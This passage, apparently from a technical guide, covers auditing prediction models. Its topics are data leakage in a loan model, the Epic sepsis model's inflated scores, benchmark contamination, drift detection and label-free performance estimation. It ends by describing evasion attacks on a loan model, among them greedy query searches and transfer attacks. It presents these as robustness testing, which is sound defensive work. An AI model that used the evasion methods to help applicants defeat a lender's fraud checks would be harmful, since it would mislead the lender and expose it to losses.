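The auditor then searches for duplicates. Exact copies appear once the loan number is excluded, and near copies share a birth date and postcode and have similar debts. Some borrowers have several legitimate loans, so the auditor gives each person a single identifier to use in the new split.

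Next, the auditor retrains the model without each suspect column in turn. Without the reminder count, the AUROC falls to 0.75. Removing a legitimate, useful feature would also lower the score, so this fall alone doesn't prove leakage. The auditor proves the leakage from the logs and uses the fall to measure how much it inflated the score. A small fall wouldn't rule out leakage either. If the table also held the date of the last letter to the borrower, the model could get much the same information from that column, and the auditor would have to remove both columns together.

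For the new split, the auditor trains on older loans, tests on newer ones, and keeps all of a borrower's loans in the same set. The auditor must also leave twelve months between the last training loan and the first test loan, because a loan's outcome takes that long to arrive. Without the gap, the model would learn from defaults that hadn't happened when the test borrowers applied. *bioLeak* (2026) likewise notes that date order alone is sometimes not enough and that the training and test periods may need to be further apart. The AUROC on the new split is 0.72.

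| Test of the loan model | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| As reported: random split, all columns | 0.82 |
| Without the reminder count | 0.75 |
| Also split by date and borrower | 0.72 |
| Live results for the audited month | 0.72 |

Part of the last drop in performance might come from training on fewer loans. The auditor can check this by running a random split with a training set of the same size, as *Which Leakage Types Matter?* did.

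The live figure has a 95% margin of error of about 0.02, so chance can't explain the gap between it and 0.82. It also matches the corrected test result, so there is no sign that the borrowers changed. It could have been lower than 0.72, because the deployed model still splits on a column that is always empty when someone applies.

A 0.10 difference in AUROC means many missed defaulters. Suppose the scores of defaulters and of good borrowers follow bell curves of equal width. At the live false-positive rate of 17.3%, a model with an AUROC of 0.82 would then flag about 64% of defaulters, and one with an AUROC of 0.72 would flag about 45%. The lender could have expected about 640 of its 1,000 defaulters to reach a reviewer, but only 440 did.

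The auditor also asks how many times the developers scored a model on the test set. If they did so two hundred times, the audit needs a new test set, which the lender gets every month as another batch of loans matures. The lender will have to retrain the model without the reminder count, but the baseline for the remaining checks is 0.72.

### The Epic sepsis model

Some inputs are available at prediction time but still make a model look better than it is, because they record what people already suspect. The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a health-record software company, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

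Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72.

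In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict what clinicians have already recognised. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports Epic's objection that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and hadn't calibrated the model to their hospital. The first point is fair, and Singh accepts that the definitions differ. The second is weaker if calibration means rescaling the scores, which can't change an AUROC, although refitting the model on local data could.

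Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model depended on clinicians. Using data from 77,582 hospital stays, they varied which predictions they included in the evaluation. They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no information about clinicians' orders.

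| Predictions that counted | Epic's model | Comparison model |
|---|---:|---:|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | – |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Also before the first order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The performance of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, when only predictions made before clinicians acted were counted. Inputs that reflect clinicians' suspicion, such as antibiotic orders, explain only part of this fall. The comparison model did not use those orders, yet it fell by 0.09 because earlier predictions are harder and have less data behind them. Subtracting 0.09 from Epic's fall of 0.15 leaves about 0.06 for its use of clinicians' suspicion. This estimate is rough because the two models also differ in other ways.

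Nobody outside Epic has measured how much the same inputs raised the company's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list three possible causes of the gap: antibiotics as inputs, Epic's choice of outcome, and poor transfer between hospitals. Their results suggest that the setting and the definition of sepsis matter a good deal. In four health systems, with a different definition of sepsis, the same first version of the model scored between 0.65 and 0.84, which overlaps with Epic's range. So leakage explains part of the gap, but the evidence doesn't support attributing all of it to leakage.

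Wong and colleagues mainly studied the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and each site tuned on its own patients. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, or 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians' first orders. A model can evidently be useful before anyone suspects sepsis. However, more than 100 organisations still used the first version as of August 2025.

A lender could repeat Epic's mistake by giving its model a field that records whether branch staff asked for extra payslips. Staff make these requests before the model runs, so a date check would not flag the field. So the auditor also tests the model on applications as they stood before any employee acted on them.

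### Benchmark contamination in language models

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, which includes benchmark questions and their answers. This benchmark contamination can let a model recall an answer it was supposed to work out. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* explains that cleaning the dataset afterwards doesn't remove the information, because it is in the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

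With access to the training text, the auditor can search it for long runs of words from the benchmark, although this misses paraphrases and translations. Without access, the auditor can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or change the names and numbers and see whether its score falls. Some researchers also look for text that the model predicts unusually well, a technique related to membership inference. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes this as weaker evidence than a test on questions written after the model's training cutoff.

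Newer questions may be harder, so a fall in score needs to be compared with an older model's results. Suppose a model answers 85% of the questions published before its training cutoff and 70% of those published later. If an older model, trained before either set appeared, scores 60% on both, the two sets are probably about equally hard, and contamination is the most likely explanation for the 15-point gap. Web search can also leak answers, because a model may find the published ones during the test. The auditor can prevent this by restricting searches to a fixed collection of pages from before the cutoff.

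In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems, was no longer a useful measure (Epoch AI, "SWE-bench Verified," September 2026). Models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores. Many of the tests OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. These two errors don't reliably cancel, so a score could be too high or too low.

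Private questions from recent use test a deployed language model better than any public benchmark. If the lender had a chatbot for borrowers, the auditor could use a few hundred of last month's questions, with answers checked by staff. The lender would have to keep these questions out of later training data and replace them regularly.

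## Detecting changed data and measuring the harm

The audited month is the latest one whose loans are all at least twelve months old. Suppose the lender has since advertised to self-employed people, and their share of new loans has risen from 20% to 50%. The auditor now uses the audited month as reference data and compares it with the 10,000 loans the lender made last month. The auditor can tell from the applications whether the borrowers have changed, but can't tell whether the model makes more mistakes about them until the loan outcomes are available in a year.

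Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that medical AI needs separate statistical tests for changed data and for harm. The first checks whether two samples could have come from the same population, and the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set beforehand. They would run the second test only after the first has raised an alarm. This saves effort, but it misses harm whenever the first test misses the change, so an auditor who already has outcomes should measure performance directly.

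### Four ways to detect a change

The simplest method compares one column at a time. For a category such as employment status, the auditor tests whether a group's share of borrowers differs between the two months by more than chance would produce. For a number such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two months in the share of borrowers below any given income. With 10,000 loans in each month, a gap of about 1.9 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. According to Dolin and colleagues, the Anderson–Darling test is better at finding changes among rare, extreme values.

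Single-column tests are quick and identify which column changed, but they can't detect a change in the relationship between columns. If large debts used to belong mostly to high earners and now belong mostly to low earners, income and debt may each have the same distribution as before, even though many borrowers have become riskier. Testing thirty columns separately also makes false alarms more likely.

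Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI), which adds up the changes across the categories or bands of a column:

PSI = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) × ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

Here *qᵢ* is the share of the reference data in band *i*, *pᵢ* is the share of the current data in that band, and ln is the natural logarithm. For employment status, the calculation is:

(0.50 − 0.20) × ln(0.50 / 0.20) + (0.50 − 0.80) × ln(0.50 / 0.80) = 0.275 + 0.141 = 0.42

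The usual rule of thumb is that an index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues trace these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis, who named the index, and call them arbitrary. They simulated samples from an unchanged population divided into ten bands of equal size. The index reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 borrowers, but in fewer than 1% of samples of 100.

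Their other complaint, that the rule misses changes in large portfolios, is less convincing. They simulated a change with a true index of 0.10, and samples of 500 borrowers almost never reached 0.25, which is how a threshold of 0.25 should behave. A more serious problem is that the rule doesn't connect 0.25, or any other value, with an amount of harm. Potgieter and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how far any band may move, for example 5 percentage points, and testing whether the change exceeds that limit.

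Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, also object that banks use the thresholds without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes. An auditor can find a proper threshold by simulation. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, draw many samples, each the size of the current data, from the reference shares. They calculate the index for each sample and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. They also warn that the index becomes infinite if a band is empty in one period but not the other. Like the tests above, the index covers one column at a time, and it can't detect movement inside a band.

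A classifier can compare all the columns at once, using the method in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016). The auditor labels each old loan 0 and each new loan 1, then shuffles them. The auditor trains a model on half of them to tell which month a loan came from and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the months don't differ, no model can do better than guessing, so accuracy should be near 50%. With 10,000 loans in the test half, accuracy would then exceed 50.8% by chance only 5% of the time.

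In the loan example, a classifier given only employment status would assign salaried borrowers to the old month and self-employed borrowers to the new one. It would correctly classify about 80% of the old loans and 50% of the new ones, or 65% overall. Given all the columns, it could also detect the changed link between income and debt. The auditor can learn what changed from the columns the classifier relies on, and where the change is greatest from the loans it classifies most confidently.

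Every loan used to train the classifier leaves one fewer for the test. A more flexible classifier finds subtler differences but usually needs more training data. The auditor also has to remove any column that reveals the date, such as a running loan number, because with it the classifier would be right every time and the auditor would learn nothing about the borrowers.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the old and new loans using a kernel, a function the auditor chooses to measure how alike two loans are. To get the squared MMD, the auditor adds the average similarity between two old loans to the average similarity between two new loans, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an old loan and a new one. For example, the kernel could equal 1 if two borrowers have the same employment status and 0 if they don't. Two old loans then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68,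 two new loans with probability 0.50, and an old and a new loan with probability 0.50. The squared MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To see whether chance could explain this difference, the auditor shuffles the loans between the months many times and recalculates the squared MMD each time.

MMD suits images and text, which have no natural columns to test one by one, but a poorly chosen kernel can hide a real change. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) shows how to choose a kernel that makes the test more sensitive, but the auditor must choose it using data kept apart from the final test. The test also becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014), the MMD shrank towards zero as features were added, even though another measure of the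 difference between the datasets stayed constant.

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that a classifier test is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular kernel, so the choice between the two matters less than it may seem. For the lender's table of named columns, the classifier is more practical because it shows what changed.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shifts on several datasets altered in known ways. The best approach used a trained classifier to reduce each input to a few numbers, then tested whether the distribution of those numbers had changed. An auditor can do something similar by comparing the loan model's scores in the two months. This check ignores changes that don't affect the scores, which is an advantage if the auditor cares about the model's decisions, but it can miss a change that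 should have affected the scores and didn't.

### Statistical significance and harm

Suppose the share of self-employed borrowers had instead risen only from 20% to 21.5%. To work out how either change affects the model's overall error rate, the auditor needs the error rate in each segment. In the audited month, the model misclassified 1,440 of the 8,000 salaried borrowers (18%) and 680 of the 2,000 self-employed borrowers (34%), for an overall error rate of 21.2%. If both segment rates hold, each percentage point of borrowers that shifts from salaried to self-employed adds 0.16 percentage points to the overall error rate.

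| Measure | Rise from 20% to 50% | Rise from 20% to 21.5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| p-value for the difference in shares | below 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Population stability index | 0.42 | 0.0014 |
| Expected accuracy of the classifier | 65% | 50.75% |
| Squared MMD | 0.18 | 0.00045 |
| Expected rise in the error rate | 4.8 points | 0.24 points |

With 10,000 loans in each month, the smaller rise is statistically significant, but it adds only 24 mistakes. That raises the error rate by 0.24 percentage points, well within its margin of error of about 0.8 points. The classifier would miss this change more often than not, because its accuracy would usually stay below 50.8%, but missing it does no harm here.

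In larger portfolios, even smaller changes become statistically significant. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a portfolio of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, though few lenders would care about such a change.

A large index doesn't prove harm either. If 30% of borrowers moved from applying in a branch to applying online, the index could also be 0.42, but the expected rise in error would be zero if the model were equally accurate for both kinds of application. du Pisanie and colleagues also warn that changes can offset each other. If one column shifts towards riskier borrowers and another towards safer ones, the average predicted risk can stay the same even though the population has changed a lot.

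### Estimating performance before the outcomes arrive

Importance weighting reuses old loans with known outcomes and weights each one so that the mix of borrowers matches the new data. Each loan's weight is the share of its borrower type in the new data divided by that type's share in the old data. This is 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5 for self-employed borrowers and 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 for salaried ones. The 680 old errors among self-employed borrowers now count as 1,700, and the 1,440 among salaried borrowers count as 900. The total is 2,600 errors in 10,000 loans, so the expected error rate is 26%.

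With thirty columns, the auditor can't calculate the weights by hand but can get them from the classifier that separates old loans from new ones. If the months contribute equal numbers of loans and the classifier gives an old loan a probability *h* of being new, the weight is *h* / (1 − *h*), so an old loan with *h* = 0.75 counts three times.

The method assumes that borrowers with the same recorded inputs are as likely to default as before, and that the reference data contain borrowers like all the new ones. If the lender had just started lending to people with no credit history, it would have no old loans to such people to weight. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. In the loan example, the 10,000 weighted loans provide about as much information as 6,400 unweighted ones.

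Another approach is to estimate the true-positive rate from the model's own probabilities. If the scores are calibrated, a loan with a score of 0.30 has a 30% chance of defaulting. The auditor can add up the scores of the flagged loans to estimate how many defaulters the model caught, and the scores of the other loans to estimate how many it missed. In the audited month, calibrated scores would have added up to about 440 for the flagged loans and 560 for the rest, giving the correct true-positive rate of 44% before any loan defaulted. The estimate can be wrong, however, because calibration often deteriorates when the data change.

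Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, combine the two approaches by using importance weights to recalibrate the confidence scores for the new data. They tested this on US census data, with 959 pairs of datasets and models and more than 36,000 batches of 2,000 records. The combined method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.97 standard errors (the typical random variation in a batch's accuracy), compared with 1.04 for importance weighting and 1.08 for the confidence method. Assuming that nothing had changed gave an average error of 1.62, and chance variation alone would give about 0.8.

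These gains are useful, but they come from low-dimensional tables, which suit the method best. Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, which sells monitoring software. When performance had changed by less than two standard errors, it was accurate enough to assume that it hadn't changed at all.

Results also vary between kinds of data. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. They then estimate current accuracy as the share of new cases above that threshold. In their experiments, which mostly used images, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. On the census data, its estimate was off by 1.58 standard errors, hardly better than assuming no change. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues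 (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, likewise found that the best method depends heavily on the case. An auditor should therefore test a method on past months with known outcomes before relying on it.

### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the same training data equally well and still give different answers about unfamiliar cases. Rising disagreement among them may therefore mean that the deployed model is receiving cases unlike its training data. An auditor who uses disagreement as a warning sign assumes that the models disagree more where the deployed model makes more mistakes. This assumption fails if all the models learned the same relationship and it no longer holds, because they will then agree on wrong answers.

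Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a method of this kind called D3M. They train a neural network that learns a range of plausible last layers instead of just one. They then sample many of these layers and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the network's main prediction. Repeating this on batches of held-out data shows how much disagreement is normal. In deployment, the method raises an alarm when the disagreement on a new batch exceeds a high percentile of that range. It doesn't need the original training data at this stage, which helps when those data are confidential.

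D3M was tested on three public datasets where the shift was known to harm the model, and it was set to raise alarms on at most 10% of unchanged batches.

| Dataset | Detected with 10 cases | With 20 cases | With 50 cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heart disease at different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

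The heart-disease results are very noisy. With 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. An ordinary classifier test detected the heart-disease shift 98% of the time with 50 cases, but the shift in the photographs only 4% of the time. Detectron, an older disagreement method, was more consistent than D3M, with detection rates of 82%, 83% and 96% at 50 cases, but it needs the training data and has to adjust a model for each test.

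The more important result for auditors is that D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods when the data changed but the model's performance hardly fell. Nguyen and colleagues found this with a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, which they ran on records from later half-years. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell clearly and all the methods detected the change. So the evidence supports treating disagreement as a reason to investigate, but not as an estimate of how many extra mistakes the model makes.

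D3M requires a neural network, so the lender can't use it on its tree-based model. The auditor could instead retrain the loan model several times with different random seeds and count the loans that some versions flag and others don't.

### Why some drift stays invisible without labels

Two versions of last month could have identical applications but different error rates. In one, borrowers behave as they used to and the model's error rate is 26%. In the other, higher interest rates have made some borrowers more likely to default, and the error rate is 30%. The inputs, the scores and the disagreements between models are the same in both, so any method that uses only these will give the same estimate of the error rate for both and be wrong for at least one of them.

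Garg and colleagues prove that estimating accuracy on unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for that data, so every estimation method depends on an assumption about the kind of shift.

Label-free methods can still catch concept drift if the inputs change along with it, and *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that many drift detectors assume they do. But *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) notes that the two kinds of change don't always occur together or with similar severity. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of models that predict who will repay overdue debts. Inflation can reduce people's ability to pay long before it affects the attributes in the model. Label-free detectors also often raise false alarms because they have trouble telling noise from real change, as *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) explains.

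An auditor can estimate the error rate from a small random sample of labelled cases without assuming anything about the shift. Labelling 500 cases would measure an error rate of 30% to within about 4 points, which is barely enough to tell it from 26%. A margin of 2 points takes about 2,000 cases. If the auditor can pay experts for labels, as with medical images, labelling a random sample is usually the best check.

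The auditor can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by dividing the cases into bands according to the model's confidence, as *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) does, and labelling more cases in the bands where accuracy varies most. The estimate must weight each band by its true share of all cases. The auditor should keep the random part of the sampling, since a model can be confidently wrong about a new kind of case.

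The lender's auditor can't make loans mature sooner by spending more, so they have to label the sample with an early signal and assume that the signal still predicts default as well as it used to.

### Splitting the rise in error

A year later the outcomes arrive, and the error rate is 30%, not 26%. The total rise of 8.8 points has two parts. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a general formula for separating them, which for segments of borrowers becomes:

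rise in error = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) × *eᵢ* + Σ *pᵢ* × (*e′ᵢ* − *eᵢ*)

As before, *qᵢ* and *pᵢ* are the old and new shares of segment *i*, and *eᵢ* and *e′ᵢ* are its old and new error rates. Suppose the error rate has risen from 18% to 20% among salaried borrowers and from 34% to 40% among the self-employed.

| Source of the rise | Calculation | Points of error |
|---|---|---:|
| Changed mix | 0.30 × 34 − 0.30 × 18 | 4.8 |
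| Changed relationships, salaried | 0.50 × (20 − 18) | 1.0 |
| Changed relationships, self-employed | 0.50 × (40 − 34) | 3.0 |
| Total | 30.0 − 21.2 | 8.8 |

So 4.8 points come from the mix and 4.0 from changes within the segments. Importance weighting could predict only the 4.8 points.

The split depends on which change the auditor counts first. If the auditor counts the rise in error rates first, with the mix still at 80 to 20, it adds 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 points, and the change in mix then adds 6.0. Both splits are correct, so the report has to state which one it uses. One advantage of the split in the table is that its first part matches the forecast the auditor made before the outcomes arrived.

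The 4.0 points could come from a change in the mix of borrowers within the segment rather than from concept drift. The newer self-employed borrowers might be younger, with shorter credit histories, and such people might always have been harder for the model to classify. The auditor can check this by dividing the segment further, by age of business or length of credit history, and seeing whether the 4.0 points shrink.

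*Who experiences large model decay and why?* proposes a systematic version of this search. It first tests whether a changed mix or changed relationships caused a large loss of performance in any subgroup, then looks for the variables that explain the loss.

Borrowers with no counterpart in the old data need separate treatment because their earlier error rate is unknown. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares old and new relationships only among the kinds of borrowers found in both datasets. It divides the drop in performance into three parts: the move from the old mix to this shared population, the change in relationships within it, and the move from the shared population to the new mix. If many new borrowers have no credit history, their errors will fall in the third part, and the auditor won't mistake them for concept drift.

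### A new population or a broken pipeline

The rise in self-employed borrowers might not be real. Suppose their true share is still 20%, but a faulty update records 37.5% of salaried borrowers as self-employed. That wrongly moves 30% of all borrowers, so the recorded share is again 50% and the stability index 0.42. Importance weighting would again predict an error rate of 26%. But most of the people recorded as self-employed are now salaried, so the old self-employed borrowers are a poor guide to how this group will repay.

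Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues show how much this matters in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026). They tried to estimate the F1 score of a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service won't renew. The F1 score combines precision and the true-positive rate into a number between 0 and 1. In one test, they increased the proportion of less active users. In another, they simulated a fault that set the recorded activity of half the users to zero.

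| Average mistake in the estimated F1 score | Real change in users | Pipeline fault | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assuming no change | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| A method that assumes a recording change | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the kind of change it assumes, and applying it to the wrong kind gave worse results than assuming no change.

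They solve this by recreating the fault on old data with known outcomes. For the lender, the auditor would take the audited month, mark a random 37.5% of salaried borrowers as self-employed, run the model again and count its mistakes. If the population has also changed, the auditor weights the old loans to match the new ones, using only columns that the fault didn't affect.

On LendingClub loans with simulated missing data, this combined method's estimate of the AUROC was off by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.021 for importance weighting and 0.028 for assuming no change. For the F1 score on the same loans, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than the combined method. On the other datasets, the combined method was usually the most accurate.

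The study also estimates how much each repair would help. In one week of a simulated twelve-week deployment, a fault had removed profile data for many users. Repairing that fault would have helped little, while correcting the coding of payment methods would have helped most. In another week, the method missed a sharp fall in performance when the share of users who failed to renew nearly doubled.

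The main limitation is that Leest and colleagues created the faults themselves and, in most tests, identified them for the method, whereas auditors have to find the faults. Useful evidence includes records of whether a database lookup succeeded, how old the data were and which software version produced each value. The lender's auditor could also compare a few hundred recorded employment statuses with the original application forms.

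A variable's meaning can change even when the data are accurate. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for advertising, the scorecard will rate all customers as riskier, although they haven't changed.

### Stress tests for changes that haven't happened

A stress test estimates how the system would perform after a plausible future change. The easiest kind changes the share of borrowers in each segment. If error rates stay at 34% for self-employed borrowers and 18% for the rest, and 70% of borrowers are self-employed, the overall error rate will be 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 34 = 29.2%. The auditor can also work backwards from an acceptance criterion. If the lender tolerates an error rate of at most 25%, the model fails once self-employed borrowers make up more than about 44%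 of loans.

Changing the values in a column requires more care, because the auditor has to decide whether to change the outcomes too. Cutting every recorded income by 10% and keeping the old outcomes simulates a recording error. In a recession, actual incomes fall and more people default, so a test with the old outcomes would be too optimistic. The auditor can state an explicit assumption, for instance that defaults among self-employed borrowers rise by half, or use loans from a past recession if the lender has them.

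Simulated results also vary by chance. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) generates artificial borrowers, changes their characteristics by a chosen amount, and measures the effect on overall credit risk. In one test, the average stability index was above the 0.25 threshold, but 27.5% of the simulated datasets had an index below it. An auditor should therefore run each scenario many times and report the range of results.

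The audit also needs to test more than one level of severity. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applies gradually stronger changes to images and shows that the ranking of models depends on the strength of the change. An average over all strengths hides this. For the lender, a curve of error rates at 30%, 50% and 70% self-employed borrowers is more informative than a single score.

A small fall in performance can also be misleading, because a weak model's performance has little room to fall. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how road users will move, therefore compares each model with a simple baseline under the same shift and with the same kind of model trained without the simulated shift. The loan auditor also needs the baseline comparison, because a rule that flags 20% of borrowers at random would be useless, yet its true-positive rate would be the same in every scenario.

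Evidence on how well simulated shifts predict natural ones is mixed. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image models on datasets with controlled shifts and datasets with natural ones. Models pretrained on a large image collection did better on both, by 23 points on the controlled datasets and 16 on the natural ones. But the ranking of those models changed. Of the four designs, a vision transformer scored lowest on the controlled datasets (78.5) and highest on the natural ones (70.9). The datasets also differed in other ways, so this doesn't directly test whether simulated shifts predict natural ones.

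More encouragingly, *CNS-Bench* reports that adding simulated images to a model's training data improved its performance on a shifted set of real images, so the simulations must have captured something about the real shift. Together, these findings suggest that a simulation can reveal a weakness even if it isn't a reliable way to choose between models. They come from images, so a lender should test its simulations against its own historical data.

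The rise in self-employed borrowers offers such a test. A simulation that changed the mix of borrowers in the reference data predicted an error rate of 26%. The actual rate was 30%, so the simulation accounted for 4.8 points of the 8.8-point increase. Using the newer error rates, 40% for self-employed borrowers and 20% for the rest, raises the forecast for a 70% share of self-employed borrowers from 29.2% to 34%.

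## Testing a predictive model against deliberate manipulation

A model can work well for ordinary borrowers and still be easy to fool. A mistake that almost never happens by accident can become common once people learn how to cause it. The auditor therefore has to decide what a real attacker could do, then search for such mistakes.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Like an auditor, an attacker may have white-box or black-box access, and white-box access here includes knowledge of any defences. Attackers can poison a model by tampering with its training data, but the lender is more worried about evasion, in which someone alters an input to a trained model.

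The attacker here is an applicant who expects trouble repaying and wants a score below 0.20, so that nobody reviews the application. They don't know how the model works, but a broker who has handled hundreds of applications may know which answers lead to a review. The auditor sorts the model's inputs by how much control the applicant has over them:

| Field | Applicant's control | Limit in the test |
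|---|---|---|
| Loan purpose | Free choice from a list | Any of the 12 purposes |
| Stated income | Can enter any figure | Up to 20% above the original; an automatic payroll check catches more |
| Number of debts | Only by taking out or closing loans | Left for a separate test |
| Credit-bureau repayment record | None | Fixed |

Whether applicants can change an input, such as their number of debts, depends on what it costs. They can't edit the bureau's records, but they can split a large debt into several small ones if they pay the fees. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that cost is the right limit to set on attacks on tabular data. Most research on adversarial inputs concerns images, where the change usually has to be invisible to people. That requirement makes little sense for a loan form, because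 there is no way to judge whether changing the loan's purpose from "car" to "holiday" is imperceptible.

An attacker who cares about money will go ahead if the gain exceeds the cost. The lender only needs a lower bound on that cost. For example, if the model withstands applicants who can lie about their income for free, it also withstands those who have to pay for a forged payslip.

Real attackers often use crude methods. NIST describes a commercial phishing-website detector that classified 4,600 samples with low confidence. Researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among them, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images without mathematical optimisation. The loan auditor should therefore ask fraud staff which tricks they have seen and test the model against those too.

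### The attack as an optimisation problem

Researchers usually define the strongest attack within a given limit as the solution to this problem:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) subject to ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original input, *x′* is the altered one, *f* is the model and *y* is the true outcome. The loss *L* measures how wrong the prediction is, so for a defaulter it rises as the score falls. The largest permitted change is ε, which in the most common version applies to each number in the input separately. For the lender, the auditor replaces ε with a limit on cost, *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *B*, and allows only applications that someone could really submit.

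For a neural network, the standard method is projected gradient descent. The gradient shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in each input. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the rule for each step:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α × sign(∇*L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*)))

The auditor moves every input by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. If an input goes past the limit, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. Durgule repeats this 20 times from each of several random starting points and keeps the result that is worst for the model.

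Gradient-based attacks don't work on the lender's model, because a decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the splits. If a tree splits at an income of $40,000, raising the stated income from $38,000 to $39,900 doesn't change the score, but raising it just past $40,000 can change the score abruptly.

The auditor uses a query-based attack, which submits altered applications and compares the results. Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search, which makes whichever single change lowers the score most per dollar at each step. Suppose an applicant scores 0.27. Changing the loan purpose lowers the score to 0.24 and costs $10 in effort, a drop of 0.003 per dollar. Overstating income by 10% lowers it to 0.22 but costs $50 in risk and paperwork, a drop of 0.001 per dollar. The auditor therefore changes the purpose first and then overstates the income, which brings the score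 to 0.19. The two changes cost $60, so the attack is worthwhile if avoiding a review is worth more than that to the applicant.

Some query-based attacks use the model's scores, and others use only its final decisions. Applicants see at most the decision, but the auditor should use the scores, because the aim is to find weaknesses before a persistent broker does.

Tree-based models can be very vulnerable to such searches. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues tested XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, on Lending Club data. Their genetic search repeatedly combined and altered the most promising candidate records, penalising any that broke the dataset's rules. XGBoost's true-positive rate fell from 67.9% to 10.3%.

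An attacker may not need to query the target. Djilani and colleagues also built adversarial inputs against other models and tried them on XGBoost. Inputs built against one neural network reduced XGBoost's true-positive rate to 10.2%, as low as the direct attack did, but those built against another left it at 58.5%. An auditor who tries only one substitute model could therefore greatly underestimate the target's vulnerability.

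### Why evaluations overstate robustness

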